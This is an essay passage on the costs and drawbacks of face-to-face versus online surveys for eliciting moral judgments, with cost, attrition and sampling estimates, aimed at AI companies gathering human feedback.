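Arrow and colleagues preferred face-to-face interviews for contingent valuation and doubted that mail surveys could give reliable results. They thought that an interviewer could keep people's attention and show them pictures, and that more people would agree to take part. Their advice had nothing to do with the moral effect of facing somebody, since the interviewer had no stake in the answer and the birds harmed by oil were not present.

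They also worried about the interviewer's influence, because most people see protecting nature as a good cause. They suggested having some people put a written ballot in a sealed box and others mail theirs in an unmarked envelope. Economists have since relaxed the preference for interviews. They now choose a method to suit the study, and many use the internet, where stated values have mostly been close to those from other methods. They have also become more wary of the telephone, because complicated material is hard to explain by phone.

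The clearest drawback of meeting in person is the expense. Arrow and colleagues estimated that interviewing by telephone instead of face to face cuts interviewing costs by a third to a half. That estimate is more than thirty years old, and the relevant comparison for AI companies is between in-person interviews and a web page, which needs no interviewer.

Real stakes add much more to the cost. If the draw in Cambridge was equally likely to multiply the Deciders' average of £12.52 by any whole number from one to ten, the average payout was about £69. For 194 people, that would come to about £13,400, not counting pay for the staff and the person playing the Receiver. FeldmanHall and colleagues excluded four people who seriously doubted the set-up, leaving 20. At that exclusion rate, a study would have to test about 233 people to end up with 194.

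Studies also lose participants when they ask them to return for another session. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks in the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, only 132 completed all five sessions, although they never had to leave home. An in-person session could deter people who would have completed a study held entirely on screens, such as those who dread telling a stranger that she will lose her £10. If those people dropped out, the study would underestimate the effect of the setting.

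Face-to-face studies also reach a narrower range of people. Interviewers usually visit several homes in each of a few areas. Because neighbours tend to resemble one another, the results are less precise than those of a telephone survey of the same size, as Arrow and colleagues note. A laboratory draws on an even smaller area. Penn and Hu found in an earlier analysis that students were no less reliable than other people when saying what they would spend, so students may be an acceptable substitute for some purposes. But this doesn't show that the setting affects students' moral answers in the same way as those of annotators in Brazil or India.

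The loss of candour may be the easiest drawback to reduce. The participant at the table could put her written answer in a sealed box, and the researchers could pay the volunteers later, mixing her decision with other people's so that nobody could work out what she chose. She would still face the four volunteers, but with less reason to worry about what they thought of her. Comparing sealed with spoken answers would show how much of the gap comes from participants knowing that others will learn their choice.

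A company could limit all of these costs by testing only a few questions in person. The best ones to test are those that divide people almost evenly on the screen, because their majorities are the easiest to reverse. The company should also test some randomly chosen questions with large majorities, in case the effect is sometimes much bigger than expected.
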